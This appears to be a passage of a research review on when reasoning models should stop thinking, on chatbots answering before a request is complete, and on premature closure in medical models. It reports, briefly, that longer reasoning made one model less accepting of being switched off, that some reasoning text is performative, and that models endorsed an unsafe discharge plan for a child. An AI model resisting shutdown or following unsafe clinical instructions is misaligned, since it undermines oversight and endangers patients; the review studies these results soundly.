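| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% → 82.1% | 35.6% → 53.0% | 58.7% → 63.5% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7% → 74.9% | 19.1% → 38.2% | 49.4% → 54.0% |

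Thinking added 29 to 45 points in mathematics and science, 12 to 19 in code, and 3 to 8 on factual questions. The pattern fits the theory that written steps let a network do more serial computation. A competition problem needs many such steps, but a factual question depends mostly on what the model learned in training, and thinking longer can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### Where more thinking hurts

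Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They didn't find this effect on standard arithmetic tests, so they wrote questions meant to produce it. A typical question mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability or a few lines of Python code, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always 2.

With little or no reasoning, every model correctly answered nearly all the questions that contained distracting probability statements. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When the distraction was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady on the probability version when the researchers set its reasoning budget, and improved with longer reasoning on the Python version.

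The researchers also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it instead of answering "one". Adding irrelevant statements raised o3's accuracy, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

In a third task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. Showing it other students with their actual grades largely corrected the problem, because the examples gave it evidence about what predicts grades that further reasoning had not.

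The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers varied the length. In one set of experiments, they assigned the budget. In another, they let each model answer every question five times and ranked the replies by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% in its shortest replies to 30% in its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers assigned the budget. A model may write a long reply because it is already confused, in which case the length did not cause the error. The experiments with assigned budgets are therefore better evidence, and the harm in them was smaller and less consistent. On logic puzzles, for example, all three models that the paper discusses in detail did worse in their longer replies when no budget was assigned. With assigned budgets, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered, and most of o3's changes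 were within the margin of error.

Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions that have no correct answer. When the researchers asked models about being switched off, the share of replies accepting it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as its reasoning grew longer, but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends, so the results don't establish a general law about long reasoning, but they are a reason to test a model at several reasoning budgets.

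All of those models date from 2025, and the tasks were designed to mislead them. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) predicts more generally that longer reasoning should do harm when a system can't estimate how reliable its own evidence is. Each further consideration may then add more noise than information, so the system does better to act on its first one or two good ones. Bogdan registered the prediction before collecting data, then gave seven models questions about one-off forecasts, unfamiliar scenarios, ethical dilemmas and strategic choices. The instructions called for no reasoning, reasoning in about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or reasoning with no set number of steps.

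Across 7,875 responses, longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by an estimated 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). Control questions with definite answers showed no such loss. The effect was clear in the more capable of the five open models, weaker in two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The result needs some caution because ethical dilemmas have no ordinary answer key, so the size of the drop must depend partly on how Bogdan scored the replies.

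### Correct answers that later disappear

Nguyen and colleagues stopped the same reasoning trace at several points to see whether models reach a correct answer and then switch to a wrong one, which a fall in average accuracy can't show. When gpt-oss-20b had a correct answer at one point, its answers at later points were wrong 0.8% of the time on competition mathematics and 13.3% of the time on graduate-level science. The highest rate, 20.6%, came from R1-Qwen3-8B on a factual test.

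Some of these reversals happen by chance. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can give a right answer and then a wrong one from the same state of knowledge. To allow for this, the researchers chose stopping points at random and drew eight answers at each. They then estimated how large the drops in accuracy would appear by chance if accuracy never really fell along a trace. The observed drops exceeded this estimate by 1.2 points on average, and by 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on a test of common misconceptions. Further reasoning does sometimes lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one, but much less often than a simple count of reversals would indicate.

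### Right if stopped now, and right at the end

Whether to stop depends on two probabilities: the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now, and the chance that it is right at the end if the model continues. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that researchers often measure only one of them. Ignoring cost:

gain from stopping = (chance right if stopped now) − (chance right at the end)

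A program that predicts only whether a reasoning trace will end with the right answer can't show whether the model should stop now. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If the model stopped now, it would be right 75% of the time on the first trace and 25% on the second. Stopping would raise accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first and lower it by 25 on the second, but the program would give both traces the same score.

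Watching that prediction over time doesn't show whether more thinking would help either. An accurate forecast already accounts for anything that may happen later in the trace. If the forecast is 50% but an observer can expect it to fall to 45% after the next paragraph, it should already be 45%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The forecast can therefore stay steady whether further thought helps, hurts or does nothing.

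Unlike the chance that the final answer will be right, the chance of being right if stopped now can drift up or down predictably. The two chances are equal at the end of the trace, because the current answer is then the final one. At any earlier point, the expected drift still to come is therefore the chance that the final answer will be right minus the chance that the current one is. If the model is 75% likely to be right now and 50% likely to be right at the end, its chance of being right will fall by 25 percentage points on average by the end of the trace.

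Tokens also cost money and time, so by the value-of-computation rule it can be sensible to stop a model whose answer is still improving.

Zhou and colleagues then measured the gap by running a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a standard set of mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they copied the reasoning trace, closed the copy's thinking section and asked for an answer, while the original continued. This gave them 379 points at which the model first gave a correct answer. They restarted the reasoning four times from each point and compared the final answers.

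Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points where continuing was tested, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses came from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, against 98.0% at the others. Studying only traces that ended wrong would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. Even the average loss overstates the case for stopping, because the researchers used an answer key to find points where the model was right. Where the model is still wrong, continuing can only help, and a stopping rule in normal use has no answer key to distinguish the two cases.

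To make the two chances differ, the researchers inserted a sentence into the trace at 90 of these points, falsely correcting the reasoning and giving a wrong answer. If they stopped the model right after this sentence, it was correct only 32.2% of the time. If they let it continue, it ended up correct 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% without the sentence. GPT-4 in 2023 seldom withdrew a wrong answer it had opened with, but this model usually recovered from a false statement in its reasoning when it could keep working.

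### A falling curve with no worse answers

Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens used, counting only the problems on which the model is still reasoning. This curve can fall even if the model's accuracy doesn't drop on any individual problem.

Suppose that 60 easy and 40 hard problems are still running at 500 tokens. If the model had to stop there, it would get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, which is 54 + 12 = 66 out of 100. By 2,000 tokens, the easy problems have finished and only the hard ones are still running, with stop-now accuracy of 40%. The curve has fallen from 66% to 40%, although accuracy on the hard problems has risen by 10 points. The fall has two parts:

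change in the curve = (change on the problems still running) + (change in which problems those are)

−26 = (40 − 30) + (30 − 66) = +10 − 36

If the model got 54 of the easy problems right, its total for all 100 problems rose from 66 to 70. Someone who took the curve as a warning and stopped the model at 500 tokens would have lost four correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues split real curves in this way, adding up the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens:

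| Model | Change in the curve, in points | Change on the same problems | Change in which problems remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every case, answers improved on the problems the model was still working on. When the researchers raised the smallest model's limit to 16,384 tokens, the curve fell by 28.6 points, while results on the same problems improved by 7.9 points, though the interval around that gain included zero.

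The selection effect can't explain the drops in accuracy that Gema and colleagues found with assigned budgets, because they tested the same questions at every budget. The two papers are compatible because Gema and colleagues used questions designed to mislead, while the other paper covers ordinary mathematics problems and models with up to 8 billion parameters. On a normal mathematics test, a drop in accuracy as reasoning gets longer is probably mostly due to selection.

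### Finding out when an answer is settled

Once a model has settled on an answer, the rest of its reasoning trace may be unnecessary. Researchers have several ways to detect this point before the model writes the answer down.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use the model's own probabilities. They asked Qwen3-4B simple yes/no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write a few lines of working before its verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with each possible answer:

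δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive δ means the model gives yes the higher probability. The researchers count the answer as settled from the first token at which δ is at least 2 in the direction of the final answer, provided its sign doesn't change between then and the verdict. A δ of 2 means the model gives one answer a probability of about 88% and the other 12%.

On the basic version of the task, the verdict appeared at about the 43rd token, and the model's answer had settled 17 tokens earlier. When the question was whether one sum was larger than another, the verdict appeared at about the 37th token, and the answer had settled 31 tokens earlier, almost at the start of the reply.

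This measure works only in hindsight, since nobody can know at a given token whether the preference will switch later. It also depends on the exact wording of the possible answers. The tasks were tiny. If an answer settles halfway through the working, that may be because the model has just written the number it needed. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to push δ towards the other answer, the written answer didn't reliably change.

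Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They compared three ways to predict the final answer from an unfinished trace. The first trains a small network, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's internal activity. The second cuts the trace off and makes the model answer. The third uses a separate language model to read the trace so far and report whether it points to an answer.

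The results depended on how hard the questions were. On a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the beginning, while the reader could identify it only later. Boppana and colleagues call the text in between performative, because it reads like open deliberation when the answer is already predictable from inside the model. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the written reasoning seemed to be producing the answer. The contrast was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS. Larger models also tended to settle earlier on the recall questions, probably because they stored more of the facts.

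Models backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large change. A "wait" in the trace is therefore not always for show, although the researchers couldn't consistently match individual remarks to individual changes.

These methods measure which answer the model prefers and how stable that preference is, not whether the answer is true, and a model can hold a stable preference for a wrong answer. In the comparison task, Qwen3-4B settled on an answer before its verdict in 62 of 64 runs, and in 8 of those the answer was wrong. The eye charts produced a similar result on a larger scale. When every E on a chart faced the same way, Gemini's fast mode gave them all the same direction in 96% of trials, yet it read only 43.0% of letters correctly overall. A model that misreads a question at the start can be as sure of its answer as it would be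 of a right one.

### Early-exit methods

An early-exit method pauses at intervals, estimates whether the model is ready, and forces an answer if it is. The estimate can come from several sources:

- Answer Convergence asks for trial answers during the reasoning and stops when they agree.
- DEER waits for a turning point in the trace, has the model begin an answer, and stops if the model gives those words a high enough probability.
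- TERMINATOR, from *TERMINATOR* (2026), uses a trained network that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the final answer has already appeared in the trace.
- PUMA, from *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), looks for steps that only repeat earlier conclusions, then checks whether it is safe to stop. Its developers argue that a model can be confident in an answer before it has finished correcting itself.

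The developers of these methods report saving tokens with little loss of accuracy. PUMA cut tokens by 26.2% on average and kept accuracy. Boppana and colleagues' probe saved up to 80% of tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), a probe saved 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B and lost less than 2% of accuracy. The losses can be larger on unfamiliar tasks. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trained a probe on mathematics problems, where it saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of full accuracy. On logic puzzles, the same probe saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

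The audit by Nguyen and colleagues tested ten methods under the same conditions and counted the tokens that each one spent on deciding when to stop. These are some of its accuracy figures for mathematics and science:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 82.4% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| PUMA | 79.9% | 65.1% | 72.0% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 68.6% | 71.5% |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 57.2% | 28.6% |
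| No thinking | 38.1% | 46.9% | 29.7% |

PUMA lost about 3 points on two of these models and 15 on the other. On R1-Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR did slightly worse than no thinking, even though the auditors had retrained it. Statistical Early Exit kept nearly all the accuracy everywhere, but it used about as many tokens as full thinking. For most methods, the most common failure was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer.

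Code and factual questions were harder for these methods. The first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and a function name, so a short trial answer is weak evidence of whether the model has solved the problem. On the factual tests, DEER lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score to 46.5%, below the 52.4% it scored with no thinking.

To estimate how much a perfect stopping rule could gain, the audit used an oracle that has the answer key and picks the smallest budget that gives a right answer. The oracle raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.4% to 89.4% in mathematics and science, and R1-Qwen3-8B's from 54.0% to 73.0% on the factual questions. Much of the second gain is probably due to luck, because the oracle gets credit if any of several budgets produces the right answer. A model that guesses at random on a yes/no question will be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time.

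Zhou and colleagues got a lower estimate on mathematics problems. Their oracle stopped each trace at its best point, which raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the smaller of their two main models and 2.5 for the larger, and saved 39% of the tokens. The tests used only 110 and 80 traces, so the true gain could be close to zero. None of the practical rules they tried raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. On problems like these, the reason to stop early is to save tokens, and any claim that a stopping rule also improves accuracy needs evidence.

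A fair test also needs to compare early exit with a fixed budget. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) points out that developers usually compare early exit with letting the model finish, although an operator could instead give every question the same budget. That policy needs no training or interruptions, and a method that can't beat it isn't picking out the questions that need less thought. In the logic-puzzle test above, the probe did beat a fixed stopping point, even though it lost 11 points.

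Stopping early can also make a correct answer harder to check. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model score how well the remaining reasoning supported the answer, on a scale of 100. On the test of common misconceptions, correct answers from every early-exit method scored at least 9.8 points lower than those from full thinking, and TERMINATOR's scored 73 points lower on Qwen3.5-4B. The scores depend on a model's judgement, but the direction makes sense, because a method that cuts the trace as soon as the answer looks stable may remove the steps a reader would need to find a mistake.

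## Chatbots that answer before the request is complete

In a conversation, the user may not provide a decisive fact until after the model has replied. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when chatbots receive a request in pieces.

### Splitting one request into several messages

The researchers started with complete instructions from existing tests. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay needs to be ready, then gives the other facts in four more messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably get three hours.

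GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the request and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user ran out of pieces. Nobody told the tested models that more information was coming.

The study covered 600 instructions and 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs of each combination. These are the models' average scores out of 100, worked out from the paper's results:

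| Task | Whole instruction in one message | Split across turns |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72.1 | 50.6 |
| Writing database queries | 87.6 | 35.6 |
| Calling software tools | 90.0 | 50.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Captioning a table | 35.5 | 24.2 |
| Summarising documents (13 models) | 21.9 | 14.0 |

On average, a model's score fell by 39% when the instruction was split across messages instead of given in one. (The paper's introduction also reports a fall from 90% to 65%, but this doesn't match the scores above. The first four tasks, which have right or wrong answers, average about 84 with one message and 49 with a split instruction.) Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as those for the other models.

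The loss arises when a new message changes what the whole answer should be. Rewording the instructions explains little of it, since models kept 95.1% of their original score when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Having several turns isn't enough to cause the loss either. On a translation task where each message added two sentences, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than with the whole document, because they could translate each pair separately.

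### Lower ability or lower reliability

Laban and colleagues used the ten runs to separate the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score, which is close to its best run, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same split instruction differed by about 50 points.

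This way of dividing the loss favors the models. On a task with right or wrong answers, a model gets the full aptitude score if it succeeds in two runs out of ten. If its success rate fell from ten in ten to two in ten, the whole loss would count as unreliability. The modest fall in aptitude therefore shows that the models can still do most of these tasks sometimes.

Making the models less random did not solve the problem. With the temperature at zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with about 3 when the whole instruction came in one message. Models vary slightly from run to run even at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

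### When the first full answer came

The researchers suspected that models were answering too soon, so they grouped conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. They could do this only for code and mathematics, because on the other four tasks the models usually attempted an answer in the first turn.

| First full attempt | Average score, 15 models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
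| In the first fifth of the conversation | 30.9 | 36.0 | 39.5 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 | 56.2 | 53.5 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 | 90.4 | 50.2 |

Models scored about twice as high when they waited until the last fifth of the conversation to answer as when they answered in the first fifth. The paper reports this pattern for every model, but DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo2, a small open model, did much worse when they answered in the last fifth than in the fourth.

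A conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, shows how a chatbot's early guess can persist. The user wanted a total calorie count for some pastries and gave the details over several messages. The model's first reply described four pastries unrelated to the problem. It interpreted the user's later details correctly, but in the fourth turn it was still updating figures based on its own assumptions. Its final answer covered only the mini blueberry muffins, about half of the calculation, and missed the correct total of 85,000 calories. This looks like a clear case of premature commitment, because the model could have asked which pastries the user meant or waited for the next message.

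The table doesn't prove that answering early caused the low scores, because the researchers only observed when each model answered. Some problems may both lead a model to answer early and be harder to get right.

The rule for ending a conversation may also distort the comparison. The paper measures timing as a share of the conversation's turns, and each conversation stopped as soon as the model answered correctly. If the total includes only the turns that took place, every conversation with a correct first attempt ended on that attempt and so fell into the last group automatically. On the other hand, a model that answers early gets more tries, which should raise its score.

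### Removing the model's earlier replies

A better test changes the model's earlier replies and leaves the user's messages alone. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations from the same benchmark and replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote a new final answer. If its early guesses had misled it, the new answer should be better than the original.

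Removing the models' replies raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100 across 2,973 conversations with five models, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.1 points for the gain. The same models had lost about 18.6 points on average when the instructions arrived in pieces, so the gain recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

The average effect was small, but scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls and fell by 13.3 on code. Scores on code may have fallen because an earlier draft is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did 14.9 points worse without its earlier replies. On tasks with right or wrong answers, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Some of these reversals probably happened by chance, since the researchers compared each new answer with the original run, not with a fresh run on the unedited conversation.

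Replacing the replies also shortens the conversation, which might raise scores by itself. To check, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 6.9 points and the long ones by 6.8, so length doesn't explain the gain.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement raised the final score. Of the 157 conversations scored as simply right or wrong, 48.4% had a single reply whose replacement turned failure into success. These figures overstate how often one bad reply was to blame, because each conversation got about six tries. If every try had a 15% chance of succeeding by luck, 62% of conversations would succeed at least once. When they reran 60 of the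 replacements with the largest effects twice, 71.7% had the same kind of result all three times.

An experiment by Laban and colleagues suggests that the earlier conversation plays a larger role. At the end of each split conversation, they added a message restating everything the user had said. GPT-4o's average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it got the same facts in a new conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the old exchange still in its input probably caused the remaining 14-point gap.

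The old replies therefore harm some conversations, much as a wrong opening "Yes" distorts the explanation after it, but in others they contain useful work. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing failed conversations, suggests a more selective remedy. It notes that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they know where it is.

### Misreading the user

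Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They think an early guess is a sensible response to an incomplete request, and that the model fails when it misunderstands what the user says next. If the user adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may take this as approval, even though the guess was wrong and the user didn't say so.

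One proposed remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the chatbot answers. It follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the original full instructions. On four tasks, the mediator raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5 to 72.6 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 60.8 to 81.9. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average by 20.3 points, while a memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised it by only 2.9, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

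One of the mediator's example rules was to use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The mediator therefore removes the early guesses as well as clarifying the request. Either change could produce the gain, so the mediator's success doesn't show which explanation is right. Liu and colleagues argue that better training alone can't solve the problem because the user leaves out necessary information. That may be true of real conversations, but in this benchmark the user has supplied everything by the last message.

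### Training models to wait

If early answers cause part of the loss, training a model to hold back should reduce it. Li, Chen and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025). In most practice conversations, the user eventually supplied all the facts, and the model earned a reward for a correct final answer. In one in ten, the user never supplied some of the facts, and the model earned the reward only if it declined to answer.

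Before training, Qwen3-8B's score on split instructions was 62.6% of its score when the pieces came in one message. Training raised this to 75.1%. The model also correctly abstained in 73.4% of cases with missing information, up from 33.5%. The researchers varied the share of practice conversations that called for abstention in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Share calling for abstention | One-message score kept | Correct abstentions |
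|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Practice with split instructions helped somewhat on its own, and a little abstention training added 7.6 points. This is better evidence than the timing table because the researchers controlled what the models learned. With 50% abstention training, however, the model learned to abstain even when it had all the facts, and kept barely a quarter of its one-message score.

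Teaching models to wait recovers only some of the accuracy they lose when a request is split across messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to put off answering or ask for the missing details. On split mathematics problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7% to 55.6%, closing about two-fifths of the gap to its one-message score of 71.5%. They then trained the model to give the same final answer to a split request as to the whole request in one message, and its score rose to 71.7%. The first stage also made models wait too often, so its results may understate what well-judged waiting could achieve.

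On mathematics, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters using the full method reached 92% to 100% of their performance when the whole problem came in one message. Telling the models to wait, or adding a check on whether they were ready to answer, made little difference and sometimes made results worse. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead improved results by training models to keep a short running summary rather than rely on the whole conversation.

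*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) points out that waiting also doesn't help when the user later corrects information that was complete but wrong. The model then has to revise its answer, however long it waited before responding.

### How newer models perform

Models released since the 2025 study still lose accuracy when a request arrives in pieces. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok scored highest with full instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna when the instructions came in pieces.

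The newer models seem to have improved less than a comparison with the 2025 results would suggest. GPT-4o lost about 28 points on the same six tasks in the original study, so the change in test conditions probably accounts for much of the difference. Within the 2026 test, Luna's loss was only 5.6 points smaller than GPT-4o's. Liu and colleagues found a much larger loss in GPT-5.2, from about 91 to 48.5, but they used only the four tasks with right or wrong answers. (They print 92.7 for the first figure, although the four task scores average 91.)

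### The case for an early draft

None of these experiments measures how much waiting inconveniences a person. The simulated user supplies a new piece of the request each turn whether or not the model asks for it, so a model loses nothing by waiting. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, conversations were about as long after training as before, and the models used up to 33% fewer tokens because they no longer wrote long premature answers. A real user may have nothing more to add, or may not know which details matter until a draft gets one of them wrong.

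Liu and colleagues argue that users usually expect a provisional answer right away and dislike repeated questions. They don't test this claim, but it is plausible for many everyday requests. Someone who asks for a birthday message can correct a draft faster than they can answer five questions about the recipient.

Whether a chatbot should ask a clarifying question depends on how likely its guess is to be wrong and how much trouble a wrong guess causes. If a question takes the user 15 seconds to answer and a wrong draft takes 60 seconds to read and correct, asking saves time on average when the draft has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If a wrong draft also spoils later answers and wastes another minute, the threshold falls to 12.5%. It would be far lower in a medical consultation, where a wrong answer may harm someone's health.

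Current models probably ask too few questions. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs by Shaikh and colleagues in which people were 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions. Laban and colleagues also suggest that users can recover from a bad start by asking the chatbot to consolidate everything they have told it, then pasting the result into a new conversation. This way, users can see an early draft without keeping it in the model's input. Earlier replies often help with code, though, so in that case it may be better to include the draft in the new conversation.

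## Medical models that diagnose before the decisive evidence

Premature closure is the medical term for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. In *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon analysed 100 diagnostic errors and found that premature closure was the most common single cause. They studied only cases already recognised as mistakes, so their result can't show how often physicians settle on a diagnosis too early in everyday practice.

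Premature closure is a broader term than premature commitment, because it also covers cases where the missing evidence wouldn't have changed the diagnosis or the patient couldn't safely wait for it. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) use the term even more broadly in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, applying it to any answer or advice that a language model gives when it would be safer to ask for more information, abstain, refuse, or send the patient for urgent care.

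### Questions with the correct answer removed

Handler and colleagues tested five models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exams, and deleted the correct option from 250 of them. They did the same to 245 of 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a collection from African medical schools. In the prompt, they allowed the models to abstain if no option was appropriate, but didn't mention that half the questions had no correct option.

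The researchers also used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and 191 adversarial queries that physicians designed to draw out unsafe answers. They ran everything with an ordinary prompt and again with a safety prompt. In the safety prompt for the multiple-choice questions, they told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the other questions and conversations, they told it to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if it lacked information.

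The table gives the share of inappropriate answers with the ordinary prompt, then with the safety prompt. The multiple-choice figures cover only the questions with no correct option.

| Model | HealthBench | Adversarial queries | MedQA | AfriMed-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% |
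| Grok 3 | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models gave inappropriate answers to 30% of the HealthBench questions on average. This probably understates the problem, because 250 of the 861 questions contained enough information for a direct answer, and the researchers didn't count direct answers to those as errors. If none of the errors came from that group, the rate on the other 611 questions was about 42%.

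The rate also depended on whether the question suggested an emergency. When information was missing, the models answered inappropriately an average of 81% of the time if nothing suggested an emergency, but 19% of the time if the patient's condition might be urgent. The models seem to have responded to signs of danger much more reliably than to missing information.

The 78% average on the adversarial queries is harder to interpret. One query described a five-year-old with fever, three days of pain in the lower right abdomen and several physical signs of appendicitis, and included an instruction to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan under both prompts, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. This is a serious failure, but the description already gave enough reason to keep the child in hospital, so the models' error was obeying an unsafe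 instruction rather than diagnosing before the evidence arrived.

### What the safety prompt changed

The safety prompt lowered the rate for every model on every test. A few sentences of instruction can't add medical knowledge, so the models must have been able to hold back more often than they did by default. The ordinary prompt may also explain part of the default behaviour, because it called for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response" on the open-ended questions.

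Grok 3 improved most on the multiple-choice questions but became less accurate on the ones that still had a correct option. The other four models lost only about one point of accuracy on those. On the HealthBench questions with enough information, the models asked for clarification or recommended urgent care in 3.5% of replies under both prompts, so the safety prompt didn't make them noticeably more evasive there. Every model still gave inappropriate answers to most of the adversarial queries.

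### Whether multiple-choice questions measure clinical behaviour

When a multiple-choice question has no correct option, the description of the patient is still complete, so gathering more evidence wouldn't help. That isn't much like seeing a patient with an unclear illness. A model may reach the right diagnosis, fail to find it on the list, and choose the nearest alternative. The test therefore measures whether a model abstains, which is only part of avoiding premature closure.

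The models' rankings also changed from one test to another. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the multiple-choice questions with no correct option but best on the adversarial queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on those multiple-choice questions but second worst on HealthBench. A hospital that chose a model by its multiple-choice score could easily pick one that does worse in conversation.

The conversation results have their own weakness, because language models did the grading. The main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested and had the lowest HealthBench error rate. The second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was tested too. The two judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.685 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

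### Diagnosis with one finding at a time

A closer test of premature closure releases the evidence gradually and records when the model commits to a diagnosis. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built such a test from 1,050 published case reports. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and then receives one finding per turn. After each finding, it can wait for the next or submit a diagnosis, which ends the case.

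To judge whether a submission came too early, the researchers defined the evidence as sufficient once the findings so far ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses. In one case, a 56-year-old man had been losing the hearing in one ear for a year. The seventh finding was a clay-like substance that surgeons discovered in his middle ear. The evidence became sufficient only at the ninth, when the laboratory reported a tangle of branching fungal threads, which identified the mass as a fungus ball.

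Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, marked this point independently, and the researchers kept only cases where all three chose the same finding. A fourth model then checked each case. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed a random sample of 200 cases and accepted 94% of them by majority vote. When the reviewers placed the point themselves, their choices typically differed by about one finding.

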